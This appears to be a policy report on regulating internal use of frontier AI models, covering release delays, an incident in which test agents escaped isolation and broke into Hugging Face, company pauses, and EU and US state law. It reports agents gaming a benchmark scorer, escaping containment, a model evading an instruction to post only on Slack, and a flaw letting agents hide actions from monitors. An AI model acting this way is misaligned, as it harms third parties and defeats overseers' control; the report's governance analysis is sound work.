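By these standards, withholding Mythos Preview looks like a safety decision. The United States had no release license for Anthropic to avoid, and the company published long accounts of the model's failures and released a safeguarded successor nine weeks after the April announcement. OpenAI also gave a specific reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and it gave up a planned launch. Safe Superintelligence announced its plan in 2024, when American law required no release license. Its motive hardly matters here, because a license requirement would have just as little effect on the company whether or not it meant to avoid one.

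### The argument against delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, tentatively argues that delaying public release might make matters worse if developers already have strong models internally. It recommends against delaying release unless the developer also slows its research and internal use.

The essay is mainly about the risk that an AI system, or a few people who control one, could seize power. A developer first uses a model internally to build a more capable successor. The successor may be most dangerous once it is widely used, but by then the earlier model has already shaped its goals. If the earlier model was misaligned, or loyal to only a few people, a test before release would come too late. The successor might pretend to be safe or escape from the company, and competition would push the developer to release it.

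Delay also widens the internal-public gap. The public and most officials then have less time to understand what AI can do, and its power stays with fewer people. Researchers outside the company can't study the best model or use it for safety research. The essay argues that a limited release to selected partners gives up most of these benefits of a public release. It lists Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview, the export controls on Fable 5 and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as recent cases, and suggests that the EU's and California's rules could have the same effect.

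A footnote in the essay goes further and says it would be better for companies to release models that can fully or nearly automate AI research to the public before using them for their own research. This reverses the usual order. It would eliminate the delay between internal use and public release, but it would also give millions of people access to a model before the developer had learned from using it. Mythos Preview is an awkward example for this proposal because Anthropic discovered the worst behavior of its early versions only through internal use. The essay accepts that internal use might help a company judge a model's alignment, but says the model should preferably be tried first in settings with lower stakes than AI research.

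#### Misuse and time for defenders

Many more people can misuse a model once it is public. The essay concedes that delaying release probably reduces this danger in the short term, but says the risk of catastrophe from models like Mythos Preview is quite low. Anthropic partly agrees, having judged with substantial uncertainty that the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview generally. Two months later, it was more worried about Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers if the model had no safeguards.

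Hacking gives a better reason for delay, because an attack can do serious damage without being a global catastrophe. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about two months. If attackers had received the model on the same day, they could have found many of the same flaws and exploited them before anyone fixed them. Anthropic now considers checking and repairing flaws the bottleneck, which suggests that even a few weeks' head start is valuable.

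The essay replies that a public release lets many more defenders protect themselves, and Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations would eventually need such tools. A gradual release that starts with the most exposed organizations could meet both concerns. Secrecy is also an imperfect defense. Just Security mentions April reports that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos Preview while it was still restricted.

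#### Help to rival developers

According to the essay, the biggest drawback of releasing a model is plausibly that it helps other developers. Competitors can use a public model to automate their own research, or train on its answers. Powerful AI might then arrive sooner everywhere, and a cautious leading developer would have less time to spend on safety.

Anthropic tried to reduce this problem with Fable 5 by adding classifiers that detect work on developing frontier models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train models across thousands of chips. When a classifier is triggered, a weaker Opus model answers instead. Anthropic says most AI research should be unaffected.

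This protects the company's lead but leaves part of the internal-public gap in place after release. Anthropic's own researchers can work with Mythos 5, while the public gets Fable 5, which has the same weights but passes some of the most relevant questions to a weaker model. The essay supports such safeguards as a way to limit the acceleration of AI research. But a regulator who measured the gap only by release dates would conclude that it had closed on June 9, even though the public still couldn't use the new model for the work that matters most to recursive self-improvement.

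#### Delay as a first step

Governments may find it easier to start by regulating release, because they can see the product and the company has to announce a date. Once officials have testers and a legal process, a legislature could extend their powers to internal use. The essay calls this very possible and asks people who support delay for this reason to acknowledge it, at least to themselves.

The events of 2026 give this hope some support, since the June export controls applied to some of Anthropic's own employees and the FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency halt to internal use. But the bill has not passed, and meanwhile each delay extends the developer's exclusive access to its best model.

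## The Hugging Face intrusion: harm from models under test

An unreleased AI model can do damage outside the company that developed it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the damage came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

### What the agents did

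The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI tried to isolate them from the internet and from each other. It also turned off some of the safeguards its customers' models have, to measure the most the agents' models could do. About 1,200 agents nevertheless found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack.

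According to OpenAI, the agents first reached the internet in that round of tests on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face on July 11–13. They took credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of the system to controlling several clusters of machines.

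Nobody told the agents to attack anyone. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. In both OpenAI's and METR's accounts, the agents broke into another company to cheat on the benchmark. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to steal, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

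Training had encouraged this behavior. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that models had sometimes earned rewards for probing systems outside their tasks, and that this became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

METR's investigation had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the material. They said the report notes any information OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions.

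### Who knew, and when

The first signs came during training, when an OpenAI team noticed around May 26 that agents were using internet access they weren't supposed to have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents taking ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Agents got onto the internet again the next day.

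OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of its response didn't yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but it didn't know whose. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. After a separate alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored. The two companies compared evidence on July 20, and OpenAI told the public the next day. Hugging Face had therefore known of the attack for at least four days before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible.

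### What a release license would have required

Selected partners had been using a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, since June 26. A license for limited release would have required approval before that date. The reviewers could have seen the model's ExploitGym results, which OpenAI published with the preview. But those scores measure how well a model exploits flaws and don't show what else its agents do during the test.

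The reviewers might also have been right to approve the product. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that running models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The danger was greatest in the stripped-down setup that OpenAI used for testing, which customers never received.

A release license would have required nothing for the research model, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it, because the attack happened before any release. When OpenAI first disclosed the incident, it described the model as "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but OpenAI's August report says the company did not intend to release it.

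A release license could even increase the risk if it led developers to run more tests of this kind. Regulators want to know what a model can do without its safeguards, which is what ExploitGym measures. A law that requires dangerous-capability tests should also set rules for how developers run them.

### What a license for internal testing could have required

A license triggered by internal use might have missed the research model too. A small number of OpenAI staff used it for research, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and the earliest warning signs came from training. To cover testing and training as well, the trigger would have to be something like the first training run or test in which a model can run code or use other tools.

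Containment would be the obvious condition. A standard based on OpenAI's repairs might require several independent barriers between a model and the internet, so that one failure doesn't let it out, and repeated attempts by the developer to break through them. An inspector could check for these barriers in advance, but passing an inspection would not have guaranteed that they held against the July agents, which exploited software flaws that nobody had known about.

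Monitoring might have helped more. OpenAI believes that the system it has since installed, which examines models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company is judging its own system in hindsight, but the claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

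A regulator could hardly have intervened during the 13 hours in which the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems, so the license would have to specify when the developer's own staff must stop. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A license could make that a legal requirement.

A duty to notify the authority of any model that got unauthorized internet access would have applied much earlier. OpenAI would have had to report what its team noticed around May 26, about six weeks before the break-in. A rule that broad could also give a regulator more minor cases than it could handle. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reports would need to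 be ranked by severity, which OpenAI's own staff had misjudged in June.

Requiring OpenAI to get permission before resuming cyber tests would have made the clearest difference to the dates. The tests restarted two days after responders found the takeover of July 5. If a regulator had taken even a week to approve the restart, the attack of July 11–13 could not have happened when it did. It might still have happened later, since the regulator would have known no more than OpenAI about the remaining flaws. The delay would have been most useful if the regulator had insisted on knowing why the agents had taken over the system, which OpenAI investigated thoroughly only after the attack.

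None of the American proposals from that summer would have required such permission. The FRONTIER Act, introduced ten days after the attack ended, would let the Commerce Department halt internal use in an emergency, but the harm Hugging Face reported was far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

### How developers decided to stop and restart

OpenAI had paused another internal model before the intrusion. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. In one trial, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, but it got around restrictions on outside access and also posted them on a public GitHub page. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already copied the method into their own work, so an unreleased model had contributed in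 a small way to research outside the company.

After several incidents, OpenAI suspended the model's internal use, added safeguards, and replayed situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before publishing this account on July 20, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

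The intrusion led to a wider shutdown. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with that family of research models had stopped. On July 25, the company ended training and use of the main model involved and its derivatives. But on July 29, staff shut down another checkpoint they had missed. A regulator that ordered a model switched off would face the same problem, so it would need an inventory of every copy and variant before giving the order.

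The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was part of the same response, and OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. The company decided workload by workload what could restart under the new security requirements, and gave safety research high priority.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* connects the decision with other incidents over the summer, in which agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents found keys to Education Department data but collected only public information.

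That pause ended on October 1, when OpenAI resumed training and internal use, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape, and some succeeded. It fixed the flaws they had used and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but it did not claim that escape had become impossible.

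Anthropic also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). It then postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the chief executive's statement that no incident had prompted the delay. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also put off full internal deployment of a frontier model and would extend the training delay if not satisfied with its progress by January.

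| What stopped | Condition for restarting | What the public learned, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of OpenAI's long-running model | Better results when OpenAI replayed past failures | Pause and restart together, on July 20 |
| Reinforcement learning at OpenAI after the intrusion | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | A two-week pause, on August 18 |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | Attack tests by agents, then repairs | The pause in September; the October 1 restart on October 23 |
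| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment | The dates of the delay, on November 30 |

In each case, the company chose the condition, judged whether it had met that condition, and set the date. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI presented its repairs to an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of its foundation's board. METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behavior, but their investigation did not cover the repair plan. In a separate review, they found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but as of October 22 they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's accounts describe no government agency taking part in any of these decisions, and no American law required the company to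 get government permission to restart.

The pauses still count in the companies' favor. The companies stopped valuable work without being ordered to, and OpenAI moved faster in July than most agencies could have. But outsiders had to take the companies' word for nearly everything about the pauses. For three weeks in October, OpenAI was training its most capable models again without having announced it publicly. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The post still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company also mentioned the delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

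### Whether existing law already covers this

There is a good deal of truth in the view that OpenAI had an ordinary security failure and that the law needs no special license for AI. Hacking was illegal long before AI agents could do it, and many companies already have to report breaches. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself, warned the public and went to law enforcement. OpenAI concluded that basic defenses, such as isolating systems and limiting what each program can reach, are as vital as ever. A general security law could require any company to have these defenses.

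Criminal law fits the case less well. The main American hacking statute, the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, targets people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face might still be able to sue over its losses. That risk gives developers a reason to be careful, but a court would act only after the damage. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

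Breach-reporting laws mostly put the duty to report on the organization whose systems or data an intruder has accessed. Hugging Face could report the attack but couldn't name the attacker, while OpenAI had the evidence from May and June but no outside victim to make it look urgent. State AI laws now put some reporting duties on developers, but OpenAI wants California to also require them to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This request suggests that OpenAI thinks the present law is inadequate, though a company may also be happy to support a rule it already follows.

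Security rules also don't address why the agents tried to break in. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's fixes would remove the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the company. METR got its six days because OpenAI invited it. A license could make deep access for investigators a condition of running such tests, and let the authority choose the investigators.

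## The EU AI Act: models a developer keeps for its own use

The European Union's AI Act does not require developers to get a license before they train, use or sell a general-purpose AI model. It does give them continuing duties, such as documenting the model and, for the most capable ones, assessing and reducing the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model even before release, restrict access to it and fine the developer, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

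It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model that never leaves the company. Andrš (2026) raises the question in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* because a research model that OpenAI kept for itself played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face intrusion. She warns companies not to assume that the Act does not apply to such models. The answer depends on how courts interpret a few definitions and on where the company uses the model.

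### Placing a model on the market

The Act treats models and systems differently. A model is the trained network, while a system combines a model with what it needs to do a job, such as an interface, tools and access to computers. For example, Claude is a family of models, and Claude Code is a system that lets one of them work on a programmer's files.

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a "provider", roughly the company that develops a model or system, when it places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or puts a system into service in the EU. The article doesn't list putting a model into service, and most of the dispute about internal use comes from that omission.

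Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for "distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Most people would take this to mean a release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, considers whether it could also include a company's use of its own model. Another EU regulation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business, and a developer that gives its engineers a better model does so for business reasons.

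The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes, as well as offering it through app stores or cloud services. But Pistillo doubts that the reading fits the natural meaning of the words. It would also leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, which the Act treats as separate events.

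### Putting a system into service for own use

Article 3(11) is a more natural basis for applying the Act to internal use, because it defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union" for its intended purpose. A developer that gives staff in Paris an internal research agent seems to meet that definition. However, the definition covers only systems, and the duties that matter most for frontier AI apply to models.

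Recital 97 connects the two. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. According to this one, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The argument that the Act covers internal use then has four steps:

1. The developer connects its model to tools, because a bare model can't edit code or start a training run. The result is a system.
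2. Staff in the EU begin to use the system for their work, so the developer has put it into service for its own use.
3. Under Recital 97, the model inside the system counts as placed on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, even though no customer has access.

The recital also makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But the next sentence, as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, provides that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), likewise limits the exception to models that don't pose systemic risk. Since the Act presumes systemic risk in models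 trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the exception is of little use to a frontier developer.

The weak point in this argument is that it relies on Recital 97. As Pistillo notes, EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but don't let recitals override them. The third step would fail if a court decided that Recital 97 adds a new way to place a model on the market, rather than explaining what Article 2 already means.

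### The exclusions for research

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a model or system from the Act until the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo argues that the exemption ends once employees use the resulting system for their own work. He finds it unclear how many of the earlier stages, from planning to post-training, the exemption covers. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so they are a harder case than a coding assistant that employees use every day.

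Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a developer has built specifically for scientific research and development and uses for nothing else. Pistillo thinks this exclusion would rarely cover a company that uses AI to study AI, because a general-purpose model that also writes marketing copy or fixes the company's billing software has more than one purpose. Under Recital 25, the Act still applies to any other system used for research. The recital also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which gets only the earlier exclusion for work before use begins.

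The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under that regulation, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research includes scaling up production or improving a manufacturing process. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific. Using an agent to get more work out of the company's chips, or to improve the reinforcement learning for its next model, would be product-oriented.

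The analogy is useful but not decisive. Pistillo concedes that some plainly scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. Under the EU's data protection law, scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development and privately funded work, which would suit AI companies much better. The purpose of a project can also change after it starts. If an internal model produces a new learning method while doing basic research, the company may build its next product on that method.

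### The case that internal use falls outside the Act

The law firm Weil takes the opposite view, answering "Generally, no" to whether the Act applies to a general-purpose model that a company uses only internally. Its answer carries the two conditions from Recital 97: the model must not be essential for a product or service, and it must not affect individuals' rights. This is reasonable advice for an ordinary business with a modest model, but it is much less safe to rely on for a frontier model because of the recital's sentence on systemic risk.

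A frontier developer has a better argument in Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. If an internal model falls outside the definition, it can't be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the word "always" in Recital 97 doesn't apply to it. This argument has the advantage of resting on an article rather than a recital. The recital's version of the exclusion is narrower, covering only models used solely for research, development and prototyping.

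Supporters of coverage can reply that the exclusion ends when the developer puts a system containing the model into service, because the model then counts as placed on the market. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act could cover an internal system built on a narrow, weaker model but not one built on a general-purpose model, which would be strange because general-purpose models are usually more capable and more dangerous. He acknowledges in a footnote, however, that the legislature may have intended lighter rules for general-purpose models.

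The case that the Act covers a systemic-risk model looks stronger if employees in the EU use the model every day for many kinds of work. The case is less clear for a model used only for AI research, because the developer can describe all of that use as development. AI research is also the use most likely to produce a sudden jump in capability.

### Use outside the EU

Under each of these readings, the Act applies to a provider based anywhere, but only if it places the model on the Union market or puts the system into service in the Union. Pistillo notes that it remains unclear how courts will interpret either phrase.

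Two other provisions depend on where a system's users are and where its output is used. Article 2(1)(b) covers "deployers" located in the EU, and the Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority. The Act could therefore cover an American company's internal coding agent if the company's engineers in Europe use it. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them, "deploy" could likewise mean more than a public or commercial release. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output inside it.

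Suppose a company in California trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU threshold, and uses it only for research on its next model. If everyone who works with the model and its results is in California, none of these provisions applies. The company hasn't supplied anything to the Union market or used the system there, and none of the output has reached Europe. The word "always" in Recital 97 probably doesn't change this, because the sentence is about which models the duties cover, not where the Act applies. Even if the model doubled the speed of the company's research, the Commission would have no clear authority over it.

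If engineers in the company's Dublin office also use the model, the company has arguably put a system into service for its own use in the Union, and the four-step argument applies. Article 2(6) would probably not protect the company, because research on its next commercial model is product-oriented. Its best defense would be that the model is still in development and so falls outside Article 3(63).

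If the Californian staff instead run the model themselves and send the results to Dublin, the clause on output could apply. Pistillo gives a nearly identical example. But the clause refers to systems, not models. The Act's heaviest duties for systems concern listed high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and AI research isn't on the list. To apply the duties for general-purpose models, the Commission would still have to show that the company had placed the model on the Union market.

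Finally, the company might keep the first model in California and sell its successor in the EU. The Act would apply to the successor directly. The Commission could try to argue that the Act also covers the first model, because the successor's code is the first model's output and Europeans are now using it. That reading would extend the clause to almost any AI tool used anywhere to make a product sold in Europe, so a court might well reject it. Pistillo's example covers only research results that the company's own staff use in the EU.

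A developer could therefore stay outside the Act by keeping an internal model, and its output, away from its European offices. Weil similarly advises American developers that distribute their models but want to avoid the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. Those developers could lose European customers, whereas a developer that restricts an internal model loses only the use of that model in its European offices.

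### Duties that begin before release

For a model that the developer does intend to sell in the EU, the duties begin well before release. They apply from the start of the large pre-training run, which the Commission treats as the start of the model's lifecycle, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). The duty to notify the Commission of a large training run can apply even earlier, before the model exists.

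The duty to notify falls on a "provider", which the definition quoted by the European Commission describes as a company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. A company that intended to keep a model inside could argue that it wasn't a provider and had nothing to notify. The Commission can answer that systemic-risk models always have duties, but that depends on the dispute over Recital 97. This earliest duty is therefore most certain to apply to models that will be released to the public.

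The duties for systemic-risk models include assessing and mitigating risks, protecting the model from theft and reporting serious incidents. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues turn these duties into detailed commitments on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act.

Signatories to the code agree to assess a model's risks throughout its life, and to proceed with its development, sale or "use" only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Because this commitment covers "use", it is the closest thing in the European rules to a condition on internal use of a model within the Act. A signatory that judged the risks of its internal research agent unacceptable would have to stop using it. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk,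 so a developer couldn't limit its assessment to weapons and hacking.

However, the developer makes the decision, using criteria it has largely written, and no official has to agree before work continues. The code is also a means of carrying out duties under the Act, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover a model the Act doesn't cover.

### What the regulator learns about an internal model

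The code requires two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across its models. The Safety and Security Model Report covers one model and its risks, and has to justify the company's conclusion that those risks are acceptable.

A regulator would learn a great deal about internal use from the Model Report. Under the measures that Pistillo quotes, the company must report how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must also explain how the versions in use or on the market differ in their risks and safeguards, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

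But this report is due when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper found that for a system used only inside the company, the main document is the high-level Framework. The Georgetown think tank CSET likewise says a company carries out the code's full risk process at major deployment decisions, such as a release in the EU or a significant update.

Officials might learn from a Framework that a company tests its models for the ability to automate research and restricts access to those that score highly. They would not necessarily learn that the company had finished such a model last month, what it scored, or that thousands of copies were now running experiments. If a developer used a model for six weeks before placing it on the EU market, as Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it, officials could have only the Framework to rely on during those weeks.

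If the four-step argument for coverage is right, and putting an internal system into service counts as placing the model on the market, the Model Report should logically be due when internal use begins. Kwon and Casper don't describe the reporting rules that way. The Commission could settle the matter with a guideline that names the start of internal use as a reporting date.

Model Reports on released models give officials a partial view of unreleased ones. A company that plans to use a stronger internal model to improve a product should say so in its report on that product, though a high-level description is enough. A developer with frequent releases would therefore reveal something about its internal work several times a year. A developer that sold nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, would file no Model Reports unless the Act covered its internal use of models.

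Incident reports are another source. Kwon and Casper note that the duty to report serious incidents applies across a model's lifecycle. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say that OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, about the Hugging Face attack. They think the Act required that report but may not require one in future cases. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already reached outside partners. If an incident involved only an internal model, it would be easier to dispute whether the Act applied.

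The AI Office also runs a channel where employees and contractors of AI developers can anonymously report problems and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A second channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model. An internal model has no such customers, so a tip about one is much more likely to come from an employee.

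### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has three powers that are meant to escalate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It can first request documents, including Model Reports, and a provider that fails to respond or gives misleading answers risks a fine. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can then require the provider to correct a violation or reduce a risk. The 2026 amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems left these powers unchanged, WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports.

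The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The other set concerned safety and security. Its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, but the Commission hasn't named them.

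The safety requests covered protection against physical, human and AI-related threats, independent evaluations, and monitoring of models once they are on the market. Answers to the questions about protection could include information on internal models, since a developer often guards all its models with the same systems. As Mondaq describes them, though, the questions about monitoring concern models already available to users. A request about how an unreleased model does AI research would be a clearer sign that the Commission thinks the Act covers internal use.

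The Commission's public statements became sharper on September 11, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents, and reports that it would not discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the AI Office's new power as applying to providers of general-purpose models. A company is the provider of a given model only if that model has reached the EU market, so the Commission's refusal to discuss availability left open whether the power covers internal models.

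The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models without relying on developers' word, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would be most useful for internal models, which no outside researcher can test. But the unit in charge had only 36 people just before enforcement began, The Next Web reported. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports it, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Even with that help, the unit could hardly follow every new checkpoint at several companies.

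### The four tests

The results depend on where the developer uses the model and whether it plans a release:

| Test | Model intended for the EU market | Model kept inside and used in the EU | Model kept inside and used only elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage before internal use | Yes, from the main training run | Disputed | None |
| Visibility | Early notice, then a Model Report at market placement | Mainly the Framework and any incident reports | Only what reports on other models mention |
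| Timing | No approval needed at any stage | No decision before internal use | None |
| Power to stop internal use | Possible but untested | Possible but untested, if the Act applies | None |

It is unclear whether the Commission could stop a developer from using its own model, because the Act describes the Commission's powers in market terms. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Restricting or withdrawing a model would do little if it is available only to the developer. A recall can include taking a system out of service, which might cover a developer's use of its own model, but a court could find that "recall" doesn't apply to a product nobody else has.

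A demand to reduce risk looks more promising. If an evaluation raised serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission could ask the developer to limit which employees use the model, what the model can access or its work on a successor. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company proves compliance could hurt more than a fine.

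A developer that ignored such a demand could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, but one that kept all its models to itself and sold nothing could be fined at most €15 million.

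## California, New York and Illinois: state laws that mention internal use

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois explicitly mention internal use, which avoids much of the European argument over definitions. None of them requires a license. A large developer must write and publish its own rules for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it for breaking them. The developer must also report to the state on the risks of models that only its own staff use.

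California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, and Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Much of the wording is identical in all three.

### Which companies and dangers SB 53 covers

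The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold through retraining. A model that started at 9 × 10^25 operations and used another 5 × 10^23 a day would reach it after 20 days. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, before it has a model to use.

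Most duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. If a company that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, trained a frontier model, it would have to report serious incidents but would not have to tell the state how it used the model.

The law defines catastrophic risk much as the federal FRONTIER Act would, so faster AI research counts only if it makes a mass-casualty or billion-dollar incident more likely. The definition covers risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so it includes danger before release.

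### The published framework and the word "extensively"

Each large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, several of which concern models inside the company. The developer must explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

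The bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the law requires developers to comply with whatever they publish. The state can seek a fine if a company promises a week of testing before internal use and skips it, but a company that promises only to consider testing has little to violate. A company also has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version with a justification, so it could relax a rule and start using a model before anyone outside knew.

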